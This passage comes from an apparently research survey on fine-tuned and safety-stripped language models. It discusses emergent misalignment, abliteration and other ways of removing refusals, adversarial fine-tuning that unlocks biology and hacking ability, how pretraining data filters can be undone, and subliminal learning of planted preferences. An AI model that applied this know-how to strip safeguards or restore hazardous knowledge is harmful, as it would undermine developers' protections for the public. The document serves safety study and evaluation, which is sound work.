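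They then taught the model 12 false facts about recent events, each separately. In one version, they generated the training answers with instructions to assert the fact and never admit that it was false. In the other, the instructions described a world in which the fact was true. The second version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Generally, the more a model continued to represent the truth while stating the falsehood, the worse it behaved elsewhere. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute the misalignment to this internal inconsistency. The persona account can accommodate the result, since someone who keeps asserting what they don't believe is a liar, and dishonesty was among the traits that rose most. But the result shifts attention from how harmful the examples are to whether the model represents them as true.

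Someone who makes a derivative by retraining a model to repeat a partisan account of an event could change the model's honesty on unrelated subjects, even if the training data contains no harmful sentences. Safety filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any of the false-fact training sets.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment results mainly from training for too long. They reproduced the insecure-code effect in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models generally learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about the task.

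These results are a good reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning often makes models malicious. The evidence that smaller models are immune is less convincing, because Vetter and colleagues caused misalignment in all four of their models, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used harmful advice, which seems to cause misalignment more readily than insecure code does. Insecure code had little effect on Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model. The original control also failed in that model, because training on insecure code with an educational purpose produced misalignment in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent without that purpose.

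Overtraining also explains only when the effect appears, not why a model trained too long on bad code would start praising dictators instead of just writing worse code. The persona account does explain this, and the two accounts are compatible if a model learns the task first and the character afterwards.

### Choosing from the parent's repertoire

The persona account implies that fine-tuning selects among characters the parent model already had, so a derivative that seems like a new model may be its parent with a different default character. The best evidence for this is that researchers could produce the bad behaviour in unaltered or harmlessly trained models just by changing their internal activity, and often produced more of it than bad training did.

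Misalignment caused by fine-tuning can also be reversed quickly, which suggests that the model's original values may survive it. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and reduced its misalignment to 0.1 per cent with only 120 examples of secure code. So few examples seem unlikely to build a set of values, but they could plausibly restore one that was still there. However, Rao and colleagues found that a similarly quick recovery in their own experiment depended partly on the good answers being longer than the bad ones. The repaired model also seemed immune to further bad training at first, but the immunity disappeared once the good and bad answers were matched for length.

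If fine-tuned models draw on a shared repertoire of behaviours, developers working separately may produce similar models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) tested whether three misaligned copies of a small Qwen2.5 model relied on the same internal parts. One copy was trained on harmful medical advice, another on risky financial advice and the third on dangerous sports advice. The researchers ranked 368 attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head doing so would be less than one in a thousand.

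Some heads might rank highly after any training, so restoring heads to their original behaviour is a more informative test. Doing this for each copy's top five heads cut misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 in the sports copy. Restoring random heads from the same layers made much less difference. The test used only nine questions, and all three copies had again been trained on bad advice. Still, the result is a clear example of three derivatives reaching similar behaviour in similar ways after training on different datasets.

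The repertoire does seem to hold more than one villain. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and discrimination, and calculated each change as

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent, for instance, is half the largest possible rise and gives a Δ of 0.5. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical overall scores on the original eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Two equally "misaligned" models may therefore be misaligned in different ways, one mostly deceptive and the other mostly prejudiced.

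The parent model also affects how far a derivative can move. Averaged over behaviours and training sets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen figure may be so low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of that model's unusual architecture. But a Gemma 4 model with a more conventional result also moved little, at 0.079, so the same training can greatly change one parent and barely affect another.

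A defender of uncensored models could accept all this and reply that the parent model can imitate an enormous range of characters. A model trained on much of what people have published can presumably imitate a Jesuit, a libertarian or a trade unionist, and selecting one of them would give a community much of what Hartford wanted. This reply is strong for dispositions, because two derivatives that recommend different things in the same situation differ in a way that matters to their users, even if their parent could have imitated both. But almost all the evidence that fine-tuning selects an existing character involves bad characters, so extending it to ordinary political or religious outlooks is a guess, though a reasonable one.

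A Jesuit model and a libertarian model fine-tuned from the same base model would share its factual mistakes, however many characters that base model can produce. Separately pretrained base models could have different gaps in their knowledge, although their developers probably used many of the same documents.

Fine-tuning may even reduce the variety available to a user. The parent model can play many characters on request, while the fine-tuned copies that Costa and Vicente tested played them more crudely and less consistently. Someone who wants several views on a moral question might do better to ask one intact model to argue each than to collect heavily fine-tuned copies of it.

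## Knowledge and capability after safety training is removed

A fine-tuned copy can behave like a different character from its parent and still retain the same knowledge. This is fairly easy to check with safety-stripped models, because anyone can download the parent and the copy and test both on the same questions.

### Exam results for a popular stripped model

A test posted online in June 2026 compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated copy, downloaded about 216,000 times, on two standard exams. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from mathematics to law, and mostly measures general knowledge. TruthfulQA has 817 questions to which the popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. Its MC1 score is the share of questions on which the model rates the one true answer above every false one. Its MC2 score is the share of the model's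 probability that goes to true answers when a question has several.

| Exam | Parent | Abliterated copy |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, overall | 84.44% | 83.78% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 84.59% | 83.98% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 91.45% | 90.77% |
| MMLU, humanities | 78.47% | 77.05% |
| MMLU, other subjects | 86.39% | 86.87% |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 40.27% | 34.52% |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.25% | 51.39% |

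The fall in MMLU is fewer than 100 questions out of 14,000, and some of it may be noise. The fall in MC1 is 47 questions out of 817, which is much harder to dismiss as noise. Refusals can't explain either result, because the models were compared on the probabilities they gave to the listed answers and didn't write replies.

The copy may not have lost any knowledge. The true answer about juice fasts is that no scientific evidence supports the claim, while the false answers confidently assert it. If abliteration makes a model less inclined to express doubt, as it did with the Qwen copy that bet on Warsaw shares, this copy could choose the confident answer even though it has the same information as its parent. Arditi and colleagues also found in 2024 that scores fell more on TruthfulQA than on other tests, so the pattern isn't unique to this copy.

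One pair of models is enough to show that a widely used stripped model has kept nearly all of its parent's general knowledge, but not how much loss abliteration typically causes. The stripped model's maker describes the edit as crude, and nobody tested a cleaner edit of the same parent, so the crudeness may account for much of the loss.

### How much a modification has to add

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a model should lose little knowledge or ability when someone undoes part of its post-training. But they did not define "knowledge" or "abilities" precisely, and critics pointed out that a few training examples are often not enough to get the best performance out of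 a pretrained model.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a length. For a task T and a target score δ, the complexity of the task is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches the target:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

C(T_δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model's parameters, θ, for free. The difference between the two is the information that the model contains about the task:

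I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

The program is whatever someone has to add to the model, such as a prompt, training examples or a list of parameter changes, plus the code that applies it. The hypothesis is that many tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once the pretrained model is available. Similarly, two words are enough to get a bilingual person to answer in French because they already know the language, while teaching someone French takes years.

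Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this on a test of school mathematics. The three pretrained models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent with nothing added. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph, raised the largest, a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, to 72.2 per cent. A program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph, raised it to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

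A smaller model, SmolLM3, was harder to adapt. Its score continued to improve until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters, which take up 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the last improvements required a program as large as the model. The developer's own post-training made the ability easy to reach, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) then made hardly any difference to the score.

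Post-training also seems to have done more than change the format, since the best score anyone got from SmolLM3 rose from 58.4 per cent before it to 82.8 per cent after it. Part of the reason may be that the post-training data included practice material for this test. No one can prove that a shorter or better program doesn't exist, so all the lengths are upper limits.

The experiments did not include refusal, but the same reasoning gives a rough idea of how little information it takes to remove it. Where a single direction controls refusal in a model with about 16 gigabytes of parameters, about 4,000 numbers specify that direction. At 16 bits each, they take up 8 kilobytes, and the parameters take up two million times as much. Almost none of a stripped copy's ability to do what the original model would not do can have come from those 8 kilobytes.

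A short program can still change a model a lot. An instruction to answer "no" to everything takes up a few bytes and makes a model useless. Exam results are still necessary because a program's length measures how much someone added to a model, not how much they damaged it. Length also leaves out the effort of finding the program, so a modification that takes few bits to describe can be expensive to develop.

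### Judgements that post-training changes

Post-training can also change the conclusion a model draws from information it already has. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six pretrained models and their post-trained versions whether a person or an AI had written each of 641 German texts. The score, d′, is zero for guessing, positive when a model tends to rate the AI texts as more AI-like than the human ones, and negative when it tends to rate them as less AI-like.

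Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity did well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The d′ of the models' own answers was mostly close to zero and often negative. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average. Gemma 3 12B, for example, fell from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries.

Post-training had the opposite effect for true and false statements containing negations. Classifiers could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several pretrained models did not reflect the difference until post-training corrected them.

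The result about German texts is an average over models and prompts. Only eight of 18 comparisons between a pretrained model and its post-trained version showed a decline with all three wordings of the question. Still, the two tasks together show that post-training can make a judgement considerably better or worse while the model still represents the relevant facts. This supports the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about what models represent, but not as a claim that post-training changes only format and style.

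The same distinction could explain why the abliterated Qwen kept its knowledge but answered misleading questions worse. To confirm this, researchers would have to check whether the modified model still represents the true answers internally.

### Unlocking an ability and adding one

An ordinary exam doesn't measure the most an attacker could do with a model. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) adversarially fine-tuned the larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models before its release. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

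The version that had only stopped refusing kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of o3, a model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. On OpenAI's own four tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. On most of the tests, some existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss or close to it, so the researchers concluded that the release would add little to what was already available.

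Some of the improvements look larger than they are. On a test that asks for long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. Most of that rise could come from knowledge the model already had. The released model did not generally refuse to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, and the fine-tuned version still fell short of the experts on that task.

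Cybersecurity tests measure added ability more cleanly than biology tests do, because the original model never refused them and web browsing rarely helped. Scores on the hardest set of hacking puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the end of refusals and the use of a browser. Even a well-funded modifier therefore gained much more from abilities the model already had than from new ones. One reason is that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general ability before release, which left fewer easy improvements to make.

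OpenAI was assessing its own product, and the external tests were a little less reassuring than the internal ones. But Wallace and colleagues probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead over rival open-weight models, because they did not fine-tune the rivals.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how to evaluate models under realistic tampering among the field's open problems.

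OpenAI's o3 is now a poor guide to what AI can do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's current flagship, including a variant without any biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, with mixed changes since its predecessors and no distinct jump. An early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused one sensitive task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused it every time. A developer can therefore reverse a pattern of refusals within weeks, even in a leading model.

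Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6.2 Astra, but open-weight models have improved too. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded several models' answers to a routine question about preparing clinical samples. The open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored 85 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 75 per cent, and the newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from one question and one grader. But the open-weight models were unaltered, which suggests that a stripped copy of a current model would have far more ability to unlock than gpt-oss had in 2025. The gpt-oss study can't show how much adversarial fine-tuning would add to a current model.

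### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a stripped copy's knowledge comes mostly from its parent, a developer can limit the copy by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the parent. OpenAI tried this on a modest scale with gpt-oss, filtering hazardous content out of its pretraining data and roughly halving several collections of biological text. The halving had no clear effect. The model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced the biological data in this way.

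For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their training data much more strictly. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

The researchers tested the models with harmless questions on closely related biology. A model could score 46 per cent on the original exam by always choosing the longest of four answers, so the researchers dropped questions whose answers other models could guess from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their performance in other subjects did not noticeably decline.

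O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles broke those defences but didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

Rathi and Radford (2026) found in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering training data works better when it removes individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With word-level filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Undoing the word-level filtering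 took 13 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing "unlearning", a method that tries to erase knowledge after pretraining.

These multiples are less impressive in absolute terms. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medical text out of the pretraining data, then measured how much of it a 1-billion-parameter model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. About 100,000 tokens were enough. When they also trained the model during pretraining to be bad at predicting medical text, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01 per cent of the text used in pretraining.

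The gap between 100,000 and 300 million tokens exists partly because the researchers measured different things. The smaller figure reflects how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve as the model picks up their vocabulary and style, before it has learned much medicine. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked for specific facts. A small amount of text can therefore undo the filter for someone who wants a derivative to sound like a doctor, but getting correct answers probably takes much more.

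Durability may also depend on the kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested models of several sizes, trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text and with different degrees of filtering, and measured how much compute it took to restore the lost ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the work in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describing filtering as effective and selective but not necessarily durable.

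A much easier way around the filter is to give the model the missing information in a document. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, and the models then did well. An owner could get the same result by connecting a filtered model to a search engine, without changing any parameters. A further defence, added after pretraining, made the models worse at using such documents, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The model's help may add little where the documents are easy to find, since a person could read them directly. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends combining filtering with other defences, both because supplied documents get around it and because researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which abilities.

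A stripped copy has knowledge without refusals, and filtering shows that a model can also have refusals without much knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions. The models filtered word by word learned this at least about as well as the unfiltered model, and in one version they refused twice as many medical questions without refusing noticeably more of the others. They could recognise a subject as medical but lacked the knowledge to distinguish neurology from infectious disease reliably.

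Filtering has worked less well against bad dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning any better than unfiltered models. They suggest this is because a precise scientific fact depends on a small number of documents, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from many kinds of text.

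### Dispositions that begin in pretraining

Pretraining influences a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on nearly the same text, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems are tempted to misbehave but decide against it. For another, they added documents in which the AI misbehaves.

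Tice and colleagues then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI and 9 per cent for the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI. All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the good examples.

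The added documents described situations like those in the test questions, which probably exaggerated the effect. But the misalignment rate before post-training also fell, from 40 to 6 per cent, on textbook questions that had no matching documents. More surprisingly, the model given bad examples ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after post-training, so models don't simply imitate whatever they have read about AI. The tests also only had models choose between two written options, which is very different from taking actions.

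Pretraining text can evidently affect a model's choices after post-training, and a modifier who removes refusals may leave that influence untouched. But a modifier could also change it. Tice and colleagues got most of the same benefit by adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, and someone with a downloaded pretrained model could do much the same. The good examples also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when someone later fine-tuned it on bad ones.

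### What it costs to change the rest

Nothing in a downloaded model is strictly fixed. Anyone who trained a copy on as much new text as its developer used in pretraining could replace nearly everything in it, but this would cost as much as training a new model. A property is "fixed" only in the sense that changing it costs more than a particular person modifying the model will spend.

By that standard, refusals are hardly fixed, since removing most of them can cost under $200. Restoring missing expert knowledge costs more, and the main expense is data rather than computing. O'Brien and colleagues needed about 17 hours on two specialised chips for each attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge, but the documents they used came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on making its data and tests. The researchers expect genuinely dangerous material to be even harder to assemble.

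The makers of stripped models have generally made inexpensive changes. Their copies know what the original models know because hardly anyone has paid to change that. Search tools and private documents are a cheaper way to make models differ. Two identical copies connected to different sources can answer the same question differently and fill different gaps in what they learned.

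## Errors, biases and traits that derivatives inherit

Exam results suggest that a stripped copy keeps most of its parent's knowledge, but overall scores don't show whether it also makes the same mistakes.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so researchers looking for shared weaknesses focus on the questions that models get wrong.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question, and both are wrong on 12 questions. If they choose the same wrong option on nine of those, their agreement rate is 75 per cent. Models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

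This measure ignores how often the two models are wrong on the same question. A pair that is wrong together on only one question, and gives the same answer to it, would score 100 per cent, although each model would correctly answer nearly all the questions the other gets wrong. Tieman and Markou instead divide by the number of questions that at least one of the two gets wrong. In the example that is 20 + 20 − 12 = 28 questions, so the pair's raw score is 9/28, or 0.32.

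They then correct the score for chance. If the two models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and h is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, the score expected from unconnected models is

expected = h × p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

and the corrected score is

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

With error rates of 0.2, the fraction is 0.04/0.36, or 0.11. If h is 0.5, because models choose some wrong options much more often than others, the expected score is 0.056 and κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means the pair share no more failures than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they always fail together with the same answer.

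Tieman and Markou estimate h from all the other models in their sample, so a wrong answer that is common across models doesn't count as a link between two particular models. But the error rates are averages over the whole test, so questions that are hard for every model still raise κ. This is a form of the baseline problem that Jo and colleagues described.

### Models with a common origin

Even identical copies don't make identical mistakes, because a language model normally picks each word partly at random. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among N forecasters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

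N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent copies. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues compared different models' published answers from two leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. The other covered 349 open-weight models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance.

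Two related Llama models gave the same answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. One can also process images and was apparently built on the other. Adding vision need not change how a model answers text questions, so this pair shows how alike related models can be, but not how alike they remain after someone deliberately changes their behaviour.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture raised it by 7.6, after allowing for size, accuracy and other factors. The architecture figure is a crude guide to the effect of descent because "architecture" here means the network's design. The models listed under Llama's architecture include some that DeepSeek and the Chinese company 01.AI pretrained themselves. Because the category mixes models related by descent with models that share only a design,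 the figure probably understates how much related models have in common.

Tieman and Markou looked for a better predictor than such labels. They collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 38 models, then measured how much space a file-compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. Compression exploits repeated patterns, so a large saving means the two models write in similar patterns. They removed the part of the saving that came from character frequencies and compared the rest with shared failures on ten unrelated tests. Average κ fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar patterns to 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity of meaning made little difference to κ, which was 0.141 at one end of the range and 0.139 at the other.

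The paper says almost nothing about sibling models. Its 38 models form 703 pairs, and one caption refers to "700 non-sibling pairs", which implies that three pairs were siblings. The paper reports no separate result for those three.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of models that judge other models' answers, provides the closest measurement of sibling models. Two of its judges were trained from the same Qwen2.5 model with the same reinforcement learning, and only the random seed differed. Their errors were far from identical but had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second sibling to a panel raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11 of a judge. A parent and its abliterated copy may well be more alike than these siblings, because the copy has had no further training.

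A model's descent also helps predict which individual questions it will get right. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used results from 2,934 public models on about 21,000 questions. Their simplest method predicts a new model's result on a question by averaging the results of its closest relatives. A more elaborate method, which assumes that parent and child models have similar strengths, improved the correlation between predicted and actual performance by up to 7 to 10 percentage points over methods that ignored descent. It needed as few as ten known answers from the new model. This would not work if fine-tuning routinely made a model's errors unrelated to its parent's. However, the result covers derivatives of every kind, not safety-stripped ones in particular.

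### Models with no known connection

Common descent can't be the only cause of shared errors. Kim and colleagues' closest match on the smaller leaderboard was between a Google model and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. The two models gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22 per cent of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related. An undisclosed connection seems more likely than coincidence to explain such close agreement, but a link between these two models can't explain why nearly all the other pairs agreed more than chance predicts.

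Accuracy explains some of the agreement on wrong answers. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.6 points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added only 2.2 points. On the larger leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy added about 5 points, slightly less than sharing a developer did. The mistakes of better models from rival companies are therefore becoming more alike.

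A less worrying reading is that models can agree on answers marked wrong without sharing a misconception. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a good model will tend to choose those. If the official answer is itself mistaken, good models will also agree on an answer that the test wrongly marks as an error.

Shared errors still make a panel of models less useful. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that when they got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.

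Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulated job market. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the firms picked their models at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared mistakes don't explain the whole gap.

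The figure is even higher for forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but that applies to people too, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap.

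Models don't all share errors to the same degree. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations between their results of 0.38 to 0.65, so one model could correct some of another's mistakes. Models from the same family also don't always have the most similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to those of a Gemma model than to those of a smaller Qwen model.

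This evidence slightly weakens the case against derivatives, since a user who replaces one with a rival company's model may gain less independence than expected. But derivatives still aren't independent of their parents, because they share everything that makes unrelated models similar, such as overlapping training documents, and also start from the parent's parameters.

### The comparison nobody has published

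No published study appears to have measured how often a parent model and its safety-stripped derivative make the same errors. Fafuła's share-price experiment came closest, but share prices are too unpredictable for a losing bet to count as an error.

Published accuracy scores aren't enough to establish how many errors a derivative shares with its parent. Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard includes Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 43 per cent of the questions correctly, and an abliterated copy that answered 42 per cent correctly. They were therefore wrong on 57 and 58 per cent of the questions, and the share that both got wrong could be anything from 15 to 57 per cent.

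A larger fall in accuracy means that a derivative and its parent must disagree on some questions. On the same list, Llama 3 70B scored 52 per cent and an abliterated copy scored 45 per cent, so the copy must have got wrong at least seven questions in every hundred that its parent got right. Unless the copy also got right some questions that its parent got wrong, consulting it would only add mistakes.

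A proper test would give both models several thousand harmless questions that neither refuses, with several wrong options each. The researcher would need three levels of shared error: *s*, for the parent compared with a second run of itself; *c*, for the parent compared with its stripped copy; and *u*, for the parent compared with unrelated models of similar accuracy. The copy's independence, as a fraction of what an unrelated model would provide, is then

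(*s* − *c*) / (*s* − *u*).

If *s* were 0.70, *c* 0.65 and *u* 0.20, the copy would be a tenth as independent as an unrelated model. Without measuring *s*, a researcher could mistake ordinary randomness for an effect of the modification.

The test would need two more copies of the parent as controls, one with a random edit of the same size as the abliteration and one with harmless fine-tuning that left its refusals in place. The parent and the stripped copy would have to use the same chat template and numerical precision. The researcher should include several model families and both methods of stripping, since Llama 3.1 lost some moral judgement along with its refusals while OLMo-3 did not.

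A rough version would require no new experiments. Kim and colleagues' list of 349 models includes about two dozen with names that describe them as abliterated or uncensored, along with several of their parents. Kim and colleagues didn't report these pairs separately, but the answers to every question are public. The leaderboard records each model's top-ranked option, so the answers involve little randomness.

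An abliterated model's errors would most likely overlap heavily with its parent's, because abliteration changes little and related models' results predict one another well. The two might differ most on questions with a popular wrong answer, where an abliterated Qwen model did noticeably worse than its parent.

### Politics beneath a neutral manner

Post-training can also hide something a model learned in pretraining without removing it. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) studied this in the political content of Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the pretrained model with the assistant Meta made from it.

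Tam had previously used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a direction in the assistant's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. For the new study, Tam gave the assistant and the pretrained model the openings of 84 sentences and measured where each opening fell along that direction. The pretrained model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25, while the assistant's ranged only from −0.01 to 0.39.

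The models' writing differed in a similar way. The pretrained model continued "Medicare for All would" by calling the policy a disaster, while the assistant described it neutrally. The pretrained model continued a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right, while the assistant summarised the main arguments. The two gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak.

Tam also identified five narrower features that responded to recognisable political arguments, such as attacks on President Biden. These features were occasionally active in the pretrained model but never in the assistant. The assistant still had the broader partisan direction, however, and Tam's earlier work had shown that strengthening it makes the assistant write more partisan text, although sometimes for the wrong side. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its writing without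 removing that knowledge.

A model has to represent which arguments belong to which party to summarise both sides fairly, so finding such a representation isn't evidence of a secret opinion. The pretrained model also took both sides, depending on how the sentence began, so the assistant seems to have inherited a range of political voices more than a lean. Because Tam found the direction in the assistant, the pretrained model's scores along it can't be read as left-wing or right-wing.

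A derivative's strong political views could therefore come from its parent's repertoire, as a misaligned model's character seems to. Nobody has shown that removing refusals is enough to bring out such views. Ko's tests on Taiwan suggest that the effect depends on the model, since abliteration changed one model's position and hardly affected the other's.

The format of a test also affects how biased a model appears. Earlier studies often found that language models lean left, but many required the model to agree or disagree with a statement. Tam argues that a model with a habit of presenting both sides can't do so in that format, and that its forced choices may not reflect any stable orientation. A stripped copy that has lost the habit could look more biased than its parent in ordinary conversation but no different on a forced-choice test.

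### Preferences passed on through unrelated data

Derivatives can also acquire traits through subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model passes a preference to a "student" through training data unrelated to that preference. A researcher might give the teacher a liking for owls, have it write thousands of number sequences, remove everything except the numbers, and train the student on what remains. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than a control student trained on an ordinary model's numbers.

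van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. A Qwen2.5 student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump as its favourite in about 0.06 per cent of answers. One trained on numbers from a teacher instructed to like Trump named him in about 78 per cent. The effect also appeared, more weakly, when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. But it was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral one, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal that their teacher preferred.

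The training also made the Qwen model less likely to refuse to name a favourite politician, even though the data contained neither politics nor refusals. Before training, the model refused about 20 to 25 per cent of the time.

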